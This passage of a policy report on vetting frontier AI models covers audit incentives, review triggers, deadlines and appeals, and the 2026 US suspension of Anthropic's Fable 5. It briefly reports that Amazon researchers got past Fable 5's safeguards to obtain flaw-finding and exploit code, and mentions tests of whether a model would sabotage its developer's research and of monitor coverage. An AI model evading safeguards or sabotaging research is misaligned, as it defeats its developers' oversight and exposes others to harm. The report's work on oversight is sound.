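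This is strong evidence because the factories that got the new rules were chosen at random. It doesn't show which rule produced the result, since assignment by lot, the fund and repeat checks were introduced together.

Central payment would be the easiest of these to copy for AI. The accord's signatories could pay into a fund, and the Commerce Department's testing center could choose each company's auditor. The companies would pay about as much as they will now, and auditors would not lose customers for writing harsh reports.

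Assigning evaluators at random is harder in AI because so few are qualified. Gujarat had enough auditors to spread across hundreds of factories, but a draw for OpenAI might have only three candidates, one of them from an organisation whose staff used to work at OpenAI. It is probably enough for someone other than the company to choose the evaluator.

Repeat checks could work for anything a second team can measure, such as the share of agents that the monitors cover or the hours it takes to get past a filter. They needn't be frequent. If the government repeats one finding in five, chosen at random, an auditor who fakes five findings has a 67 percent chance of being caught. But the second team needs the same access as the first, and developers will like granting it even less the second time.

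The comparison with pollution audits in Gujarat is weakest where an AI auditor has no way to measure the answer. An engineer in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions with a probe and compare the reading with a legal limit. Auditors who filed false reports were being dishonest, which better incentives can fix. No equivalent test shows whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, and there is no legal limit to compare a result with, so an AI auditor who is independent, well paid and completely honest can still be wrong.

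The factories also had a regulator that could punish them for high readings. When a truthful audit goes to a company's own board under a nonbinding accord, the company may fix the problem, as Anthropic did with some of METR's findings, but reviewers have much less reason to count on it.

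## Which developers must answer, and in how much detail

A vetting regime needs a trigger, which is a fact about a model or its developer that brings it into review. No government has enough reviewers to check 30 answers from every developer, and a company that makes a recipe chatbot has nothing useful to say about pathogens. The usual trigger is a numerical threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. Risk rises gradually, but a threshold can bring one model into review and exclude another that is nearly identical.

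California's SB 53 includes some sensible criteria for choosing a trigger. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A good trigger should also track danger, and none of those below does well on all four criteria.

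### Five triggers

The most common trigger is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26, ten times as high, and computation used for any later fine-tuning counts toward it. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start, and models that use more tend to be more capable.

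Outsiders have a harder time measuring computation. In mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI listed 33 public models that had probably passed 10^25 operations and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. When a developer publishes too little, the group may estimate computation from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the model exceeded California's threshold.

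A developer can also build a very capable model without exceeding the training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and letting the model compute for longer while it answers. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training may take only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try many times. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds distillation, which gives a small model much of a larger one's ability.

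That paper proposes measuring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training computation and the computation it uses to answer. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of another's computation would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much per answer. Training is over by the time of release, but each user can decide how long the model works, so a regulator would have to set a standard budget, such as the 100 million tokens that Britain's institute allowed Mythos Preview.

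Revenue is much easier to check, since accountants already check it. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the state's lawmakers first added a revenue test, at $100 million, to spare small start-ups. In a later analysis, the committee wrote that they had raised the threshold to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Even at the lower figure, only two developers were known to meet both the revenue and the computation tests, according to *SB 53 FAQs*.

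Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to answer, but it has little to do with whether the company's model is dangerous. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue. A company whose sales jump from $200 million to $5 billion in one year isn't subject to the heavier duties until the next year.

Measured capability indicates danger much better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It also suggests separate thresholds for particular risks, so a specialised biology model could qualify without being good at anything else. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs review, and a developer that wants to avoid review can test it less thoroughly.

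The American scheme selects models by capability, measured by classified hacking tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should still be able to predict before training ends whether its model will qualify. She points out that the US government published the key lengths that brought encryption products under its export controls but kept its assessment methods secret. It could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

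How a model is released matters because a developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it. According to the think tank interface, the EU code's transparency chapter exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. But release is a poor trigger for review by itself, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that was most active in the Hugging Face break-in.

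Writing for CEPA, James Lewis proposes self-submission backed by penalties, which he considers the easiest approach because so many AI products already exist. He wants federal guidelines to help companies decide what to submit, and he wants the government to negotiate any thresholds with industry.

As with fines for false answers, the deterrent depends on how likely developers think they are to be caught. If submitting a model costs $5 million, a $400 million penalty should persuade a developer that sees a 10 percent chance of having to pay it, but it won't persuade one that has barely tested its model and puts the chance at 1 percent. The penalty therefore works best on developers who were careful anyway. One way around this is to require a short standard test and penalise anyone who skips it, since a skipped test is far easier to prove than a bad judgement. Under Lewis's safe harbour, developers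 might instead submit everything to get the legal protection, leaving the reviewers with a long queue.

| Trigger | Can the developer tell in advance? | Can outsiders check? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes | Only roughly | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Revenue | Mostly | Yes, from accounts | Well-funded companies with few sales |
| Measured capability | Not reliably | Yes, with access to the model | Abilities that lazy testing didn't find |
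| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Harm from models kept inside the company |
| Self-submission | Depends on the guidelines | Often only after harm | Careless developers |

De Mooy concludes that computation can be used to screen for risk but does not define it. She would combine any such screen with capability tests, checks for changes after training, and information about release, reach and incidents.

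### How a fixed threshold drifts

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. If algorithms improve *g*-fold a year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The time until it takes a tenth as many is

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*.

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold each year, the same reduction will take about 1.3 years. California enacted its threshold in September 2025, so the sixfold rate would produce this reduction by January 2027, about when the Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due. Developers could then train a model with the abilities lawmakers had in mind using far fewer operations than the threshold.

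Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects in its central scenario that the computation used in the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold that covers only the few largest models today will soon cover many ordinary ones as well.

These two trends require opposite corrections. A government that wants to keep catching one particular danger, such as useful help with a pathogen, has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If it wants to catch only the most advanced models, where unfamiliar abilities are likely to appear first, it has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. A single threshold can't do both, so capability tests are probably better for catching known dangers, and computation for deciding where to look for new ones.

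### How many models each threshold will catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will have passed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI computation, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals.

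| By the end of | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models have passed 10^26 so far. The forecasts may be too high, or developers may be publishing too little for an accurate count.

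The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list already came from about a dozen developers. The chairs warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to raise it, consider capability, or give providers a quick way to show that a model above the threshold doesn't belong there.

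Another remedy is to tie the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering new models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's computation would apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. That would keep the reviewers' workload steady, but one huge training run could put every other model out of scope. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25, so training Grok-3 would have put GPT-4o below the threshold even though GPT-4o was no safer than before.

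### A short screen, then fuller questions

If the questions get harder only when the answers give cause for concern, the trigger doesn't have to be so precise. A regulator could start by asking every developer of a general-purpose model something like this:

> 1. Did training take more than 10^25 operations, including fine-tuning and the training of any larger model you distilled?
> 2. Did the model exceed the published score on a short test of hacking, biology, chemistry or independent action?
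> 3. Has this model or a similar one caused a serious incident or a near miss?
> 4. Will the public be able to download the model?
> 5. Can the model use the internet, passwords or your research systems without a person approving each step?

A developer that answers no to the first three questions doesn't have to answer any more. A yes to question 4 or 5 shouldn't trigger further review by itself, because hobbyists release plenty of harmless models, but it should lead to more detailed questions if the developer also answered yes to any of the first three. Heron exceeds the published scores for hacking and biology but not for chemistry, so its developer would have to answer the fuller questions from the earlier sections about hacking and biology but could skip those about chemical weapons. Reviewers would reserve independent testing for models whose answers left serious doubt or whose release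 depended mainly on safeguards.

Suppose that 200 models a year go through the screen and five of them are dangerous enough to need testing. If the screen catches 95 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, about 24 developers will get the fuller questions. If those questions catch 95 percent of the dangerous models among those flagged and clear three-quarters of the harmless ones, about nine models will go on to testing.

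Each stage misses some dangerous models, and together the two miss nearly 10 percent of them, or about one every two years. A more sensitive screen that catches 99 percent of dangerous models and flags 20 percent of the others would cut that to about one every three years, but 20 more developers would have to answer the fuller questions. The screen should therefore lean towards false alarms, because asking unnecessary questions usually does much less harm than missing a dangerous model.

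The EU code already has a version of this. Developers run light, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as when the model reaches a certain amount of training or a wider group of users. They must then assess the model more deeply if the tests, monitoring or incidents give them reason to. The weakness is that developers choose these points themselves, so a reviewer should ask why they chose them.

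### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have to complete a questionnaire when they automate administrative decisions, and the total score determines what precautions they must take. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the arithmetic in its current version, dated May 2026:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score.
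2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. If it gets at least 80 percent of these, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score.
3. It divides the result by 169. Up to 25 percent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

Higher levels bring stricter duties, including more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions. Level I requires no peer review, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows for a tool that helps officials handle claims. At Level II, the department must consult at least one outside or otherwise qualified expert and publish the review or a plain summary of it, according to an assessment completed by the immigration department, IRCC (2023).

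Consider an invented system that sorts applications for fishing licences and has a raw score of 48.

| Version of the answers | Raw score | Mitigation | Final score | Share of 169 | Level | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation just short | 48 | 61 | 48 | 28.4% | II | Yes |
| One more mitigation point | 48 | 62 | 40.8 | 24.1% | I | No |
| Three risk answers "unknown" | 42 | 30 | 42 | 24.9% | I | No |

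One extra mitigation point, perhaps from a better audit trail, removes the duty to get a review. The deduction changes a system's level only when its raw score is near a boundary. At the lowest boundary, it helps systems with raw scores of roughly 44 to 49, while a system with 60 points would stay at Level II regardless of its mitigation. A deduction that grew with the mitigation score would reward every improvement and give departments less reason to seek one last point.

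The last row of the table shows a worse problem. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department with mediocre mitigation therefore avoids peer review if it doesn't know the answers to three questions that would have added two points each. When an AI model's abilities are untested, the rule should be to choose the highest-scoring option.

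Departments could also adjust their answers until they get the level they want. They score themselves, as World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* says they can use the tool as many times as they need. But they must publish the final results, have documentary evidence ready on request, and complete the questionnaire again before the system goes into use. A reviewer could add a further check by asking for every earlier version of the answers.

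The Canadian government built the tool for its own decisions about matters such as permits and benefits, so many of the questions concern privacy and fairness. The impact section is worth 52 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 31 percent and count as moderate. Adding up points may be reasonable when many small harms accumulate, but it is a bad way to judge an otherwise harmless model that can help someone make a pathogen. A screen for frontier models should therefore let a single bad answer trigger further questions.

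### When a reviewed model changes

Developers may update a model every few weeks. An update doesn't call for a full new review, but it would be reckless to ignore it, because a newer version of Mythos Preview completed an attack that the previous version had failed to complete a month earlier.

Under the EU code, a developer must update its Model Report if its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, new tools and more computation while the model answers can all undermine that justification. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before the change reaches the market. The code therefore covers computation used while the model answers, which the AI Act's threshold does not count.

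The code also requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. For each risk, the developer must show that it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, that the new model scores at most trivially higher on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, and that no other known difference would materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models.

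The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and it gives the others similar safeguards, it will have little left to do for them.

A rule like this could let risk creep upwards. If each new model were 3 percent more capable than the last, and each increase counted as trivial, the tenth new model would be 34 percent more capable than the original. The code largely prevents this by requiring that the older model has itself been through a full assessment. Models on the market before the code was published in July 2025 are exempt from this requirement, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. If the older model later no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another model for the comparison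 or complete the assessment it skipped.

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them, and what could go wrong. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays might get permission to retrain it on images from new hospitals, provided that the software still finds at least 95 percent of the fractures in a fixed test set, but the plan wouldn't let the company add cancer diagnosis.

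Heron's developer could propose something similar for its monthly updates. It would test each update with 60 hacking attempts and a day of attacks on the filters, then release it if both results stayed within agreed limits. This would save both sides a lot of work on routine changes. This approach suits a frontier model less well than an X-ray reader, because training that improves a model's programming may also improve abilities that nobody thought to test. The plan should therefore exclude large training runs and new tools, and it should expire after a few months.

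### Answering once for several authorities

A developer shouldn't have to repeat a test of 300 hacking attempts for each regulator, because the result means the same in Brussels as in Sacramento. Duplication is fairly easy to avoid across California, New York and Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the three states' thresholds are materially identical and that a developer ready for the California and New York laws needs only modest adjustments for the Illinois law until audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard. Where they differ, a developer can often follow the strictest. For example, if it reports every critical incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, it will also meet California's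 15-day deadline.

Some laws explicitly allow reuse. California accepts a transparency report included in a longer system card. It can also recognise a federal rule on incident reports that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then satisfies the state's requirement, but breaking that rule would also break California's law. Latham & Watkins describe a similar provision in Illinois. In the EU, developers can cite information they have already given the AI Office instead of repeating it.

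Evidence is easier to reuse than conclusions because authorities ask about different risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while the EU also asks about large-scale manipulation. A developer could therefore write one shared file of test results and safeguards, with a short supplement for each authority. If the file contained a mistake, every authority could end up relying on it. To reduce that risk, each authority could retest a different part of the file and share its findings with the others.

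### Small firms, and the gaps that exemptions leave

A firm's size affects how much paperwork it can handle, but not how dangerous a given model is. The EU code handles this reasonably well. Smaller companies still have to assess the risks, but they may give less detail in their Model Reports, put one board member in charge of overseeing risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

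California exempts smaller frontier developers from publishing any risk assessment. That is harder to justify, because a company that can train a model with more than 10^26 operations is not a struggling start-up. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, and Anthropic's comments suggest it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the same price per operation, reaching California's threshold would cost roughly $100 million.

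Critics of exemptions can cite the law itself, in which California's Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. For example, a small firm might distill Heron's abilities into a model that anyone can download for free. That model would have no effective safeguards, so by the earlier estimate it could add five times as much risk as Heron while falling below every computation and revenue threshold.

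Giving every developer a full review would still be a poor solution. If ten large models each have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and 100 exempt models each have a 0.1 percent chance, the exempt models would account for a sixth of the expected danger but ten-elevenths of the review work. A short screen for every developer, regardless of size, would catch the copy of Heron through its test scores and end the review after five questions for nearly all the others.

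A screen only detects dangers that somebody thought to include, so some gaps will remain. How long they stay open depends on who can change the rules. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the European Commission can revise its computation threshold and add new benchmarks without a full vote of Parliament. California's lawmakers considered letting the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but chose yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology instead. A gap in California's law will therefore stay open until the Legislature votes to close it.

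## Deadlines, decisions and appeals

After a developer submits its answers, it needs to know when the reviewer will decide, what the possible decisions are, and how to challenge a decision it thinks is wrong. Its customers need to know too, because a hospital that uses a model to defend its network could lose that protection overnight if the government restricts the model. In the summer of 2026, the American government restricted models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI without published rules on deadlines, possible decisions or appeals.

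### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later the US government applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to both versions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent a letter about the controls.

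The letter barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

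The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to The Next Web (2026), Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way, who argues for mandatory review in *Check Before Launch* (2026), writes that the officials who received the warning had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations.

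The export controls began on 12 June and ended 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users got access back on 1 July, after 19 days, though some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 earlier, following government approval on 26 June. Sources differ on the length of the suspension. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* counts 18 days, De Mooy counts 19, and the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds down to two weeks.

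Anthropic reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still built a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also says that the Commerce Department's testing center tried the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it isn't clear what the suspension achieved. But this account comes from the company that lost access to its own product, and the government has not published an analysis to compare it with.

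Suspending the model at once may have been reasonable, because nobody could be sure on the first day how serious the flaw was. Keeping the controls in place for 18 days without a written explanation is much harder to defend. No rule required the government to give reasons. Such a rule would have made it tell Anthropic what evidence it relied on and what the company had to fix. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Outsiders can't tell whether the government made any of these promises a condition of lifting the controls.

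### The gated release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at around 20 companies and reports that the government had approved them. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" on social media.

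Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government cleared a broad launch on 8 July and the public got the model the next day. The restricted period therefore lasted 13 days. That isn't long, but OpenAI could not have known on 26 June how long the restriction would last.

Executive Order 14409 would not have helped, because it sets no limit on the time between the first release to trusted partners and the public release. If the government asks for a preview every time, a developer could go through 30 days of review before the preview and then wait indefinitely to launch.

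The choice of partners also needed a rule, because a security company that gets a powerful model two weeks before its competitors can win customers from them. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had approved access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

### What a developer should be able to find out

De Mooy proposes a simple test of the whole process: whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions. What makes a model subject to review? How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? Who decides who gets early access? What can a developer do about a wrong decision? What will the public be told?

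The table covers the steps of a submission, from arrival to outcome. At most steps, the safest rule and the rule developers would like best are both bad, but there is usually a workable one between them.

| Step | Safest choice | Best for the developer | A design that serves both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the clock | When the file is complete and the model is final | On submission | On submission, unless the reviewer lists what is missing within three days |
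| Pausing it | For any question | Never | Once, for a single list of questions |
| Time runs out | The model waits | The model goes out | The model goes out unless a named official signs one short extension |
| Outcome | A broad power to refuse | Advice only | A fixed list, with restriction only under a named law |
| Reasons | None that could help an attacker | All the evidence | Written reasons with narrow redactions |
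| Appeal | The restriction stays in force throughout | The restriction lifts at once | It stays for 14 days, then lapses unless an independent body confirms it |
| Publication | All findings that don't help attackers | Nothing | Dates and outcomes, with test details kept secret |

### Starting and pausing the clock

If the review period starts on submission, a developer can send an empty folder and wait for the deadline. If it starts when the reviewer declares the file complete, a slow reviewer can delay the start for weeks. Giving the reviewer three days to check that the file is complete deals with both problems, provided that the file counts as complete if the reviewer doesn't reply.

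The model must also be close to its final version. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that White House officials were encouraging companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Testing a near-final model makes the results more reliable but leaves little time to fix anything before launch. Heron's developer could avoid this by sending its documents and an early version two months ahead for non-binding comments. The formal review period would start when it sent the final version. If it then changed the hacking filter, reviewers would restart only the hacking questions.

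Another weakness of Executive Order 14409 is that it allows up to 30 days of access but sets no minimum. A developer could offer the government a single weekend with the model and still comply.

Pauses can make a deadline meaningless. A reviewer who stops a 30-day clock three times for ten days each takes 60 days and still meets the deadline. The FDA's 90-day target for most medical devices similarly excludes time spent waiting for the company's answers. The exclusion is reasonable, because otherwise a company could use up the agency's review time by answering slowly. But the authority should also publish the total time, since that is how long patients or customers waited.

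### When time runs out

Suppose the deadline for reviewing Heron arrives with one test unfinished. The reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm, and that the test would reveal half of such flaws in time to prevent the harm. Finishing the test is therefore worth $25 million. If each day of delay costs $1 million, it makes sense to hold the model for up to 25 days. If the chance of a flaw were only 0.1 percent, the test would be worth $500,000, and the reviewers should hold the model for no more than half a day.

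No single default is right in both cases. De Mooy favours release when the deadline passes, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its basis. Anyone who wants a delay must then justify it. A single extension of perhaps ten days, signed by an official named on the record, would allow time to finish most outstanding tests without giving reviewers much reason to work slowly.

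American merger law has set staged deadlines since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. If the authorities raise no objection in that time, the merger can go ahead. If they are worried, they send a "second request" for information, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. If they still want to stop the merger, they have to persuade a court. Easy cases therefore finish quickly, and companies that answer slowly lengthen only their own wait.

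A similar clock for AI might give every reviewed model 14 days and add 30 for those that raise serious doubts. If one model in five needed the second stage, the average review would take 20 days (0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 44), compared with 30 under a single 30-day deadline, and reviewers would have 44 days for the hard cases. In merger review, second requests often demand enormous numbers of documents and take many months to answer, by which time a frontier model may be out of date. AI reviews should avoid this by capping the length of the second stage and limiting what reviewers can ask for.

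The best evidence that deadlines can damage safety comes from medicines. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has committed to deadlines for its decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals clustered just before those deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of acquiring the most serious type of warning label. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

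FDA staff disputed some of the data in the analysis and argued that the result did not hold up when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter's team stood by its main conclusion, and in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longest to review and would have caused more trouble under any timetable. The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the harm.

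It is still a warning for AI, because the FDA's deadlines are less strict than a default to release. An FDA reviewer who is short of time can refuse approval or ask for more evidence, whereas under De Mooy's rule the model would be released automatically. Reviewers can reduce the danger by starting with the tests most likely to change their decision. They should also monitor a model more closely after release if they cleared it in the last few days before the deadline.

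### Decisions and the reasons for them

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five outcomes. Applied to Heron, they could look like this:

- **Proceed.** The developer can offer Heron to any customer.
- **Proceed with conditions.** The developer can do so if it limits how much security work new customers can request.
- **Limited deployment.** Only security firms that the developer has vetted get access.
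- **Bounded delay.** The launch waits ten days while reviewers retest a filter.
- **Restriction.** The government stops the release under a law that it names.

A fixed list of outcomes makes it harder to leave a developer without a clear decision, as happened to OpenAI during its preview. It also encourages reviewers to consider lighter measures. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's discovery is right, "proceed with conditions" would have been enough for Fable 5, with the new filter as the condition. Shutting the model down would then fail the necessity test. In a review-only regime, the first four outcomes would only be advice.

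Reasons are useful only if they refer to a standard, and in June there was no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if weaker models could do the same work. A single prompt, already circulating online, that turned Heron into a tool for attacking any hospital would score high on all four.

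The companies being judged would write the scale, which is an obvious drawback. A government reviewer could adopt the four criteria but set the cut-off scores itself. The decision letter would then give each score and the evidence for it, much as an FDA deficiency letter ties each request to what the company submitted. With such a letter, which might have been two pages long, Anthropic could have responded in June by disputing the first score with test results from other models, instead of guessing what the government was worried about.

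### Who hears an appeal

De Mooy would give developers a written explanation, a specified way to get any restriction lifted, and an appeal to another government authority. She describes these as minimum rights in every other field, including medicines, aviation and export controls. This slightly overstates the rights available under export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of those decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of government agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Executive Order 14409 also gives developers no grounds to sue.

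European developers are better off because they can challenge a binding Commission decision before the EU's General Court. They normally have two months to file. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The case may take years, so a developer could win long after anyone wanted to use the model.

A panel of perhaps three technical experts with security clearances would be better suited than a judge to decide whether a filter works. It could do so in ten days and leave questions of law to the courts. None of its members should have taken part in the original decision. Such experts are scarce, and many have worked for a big developer, so the panel may have to include people from a university or from Britain's institute.

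Emergencies need different treatment because the government sometimes has to act before anyone can hold a hearing. In American federal courts, an emergency order issued without hearing the other side normally lapses within 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause. Under a similar rule, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to justify the suspension to somebody independent or let it end.

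A developer can usually appeal a refusal, but a hospital that fears the model will be used to attack it can't appeal a release. Over time this may make reviewers more lenient, since only their strict decisions get overturned. Letting the public appeal every release would cause very long delays. A lighter remedy is to let any member of the testing team record a written objection, which a more senior official must answer before the model is released.

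### What the government keeps secret, and why

Companies at the White House meeting on 4 August could read the framework but not scan or photograph it, and were still relying on memory by 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The people Axios interviewed were unclear about how to approach the government, who reviews the models, and how to define a covered model. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed as unresolved which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's institute tests American models before release, so a ban on sharing would remove one of the few independent checks.

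Reported parts of the text look sensible. The August *Scoop* describes secure storage for models under review, limits on employees' access, and detailed logs of who uses them. These rules protect developers from theft and leaks, and knowing that they exist probably wouldn't help an attacker.

Officials and their defenders have given several reasons for the secrecy. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports two, national security and the fact that the document is still changing. A White House official gave a third in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying the government won't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. A better reason comes from a Semafor columnist, who thinks the scheme's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, and that a government would want to keep that private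 anyway.

These reasons may justify hiding the tests and their results, but not the procedure, because a foreign spy would learn nothing useful from the length of a pause or the name of an appeals panel. A document that is still changing can also be public, since governments routinely publish drafts and amendments. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

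Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme less effective. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry worries that companies that missed the briefing won't opt in because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. A reviewer would especially want to hear from a start-up that has a dangerous model but no contacts in Washington.

De Mooy proposes a modest minimum for what the government should publish. Each year it would report how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also announce any restriction promptly and explain the basis for it. If it failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it. Lewis, who disagrees with her about much else, also leans towards openness and suggests publishing at least the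 names of the models submitted. The names should be published after launch, because releasing them earlier could reveal a company's plans to competitors.

Publishing outcomes also discourages developers from overstating what a review covered. A company that took part in the American scheme could advertise that its model "completed government review". Customers might think this meant the model was safe, when the government had tested only its hacking abilities. A public notice that named the risks reviewed would make it much harder to mislead customers in this way.

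### Safe harbour

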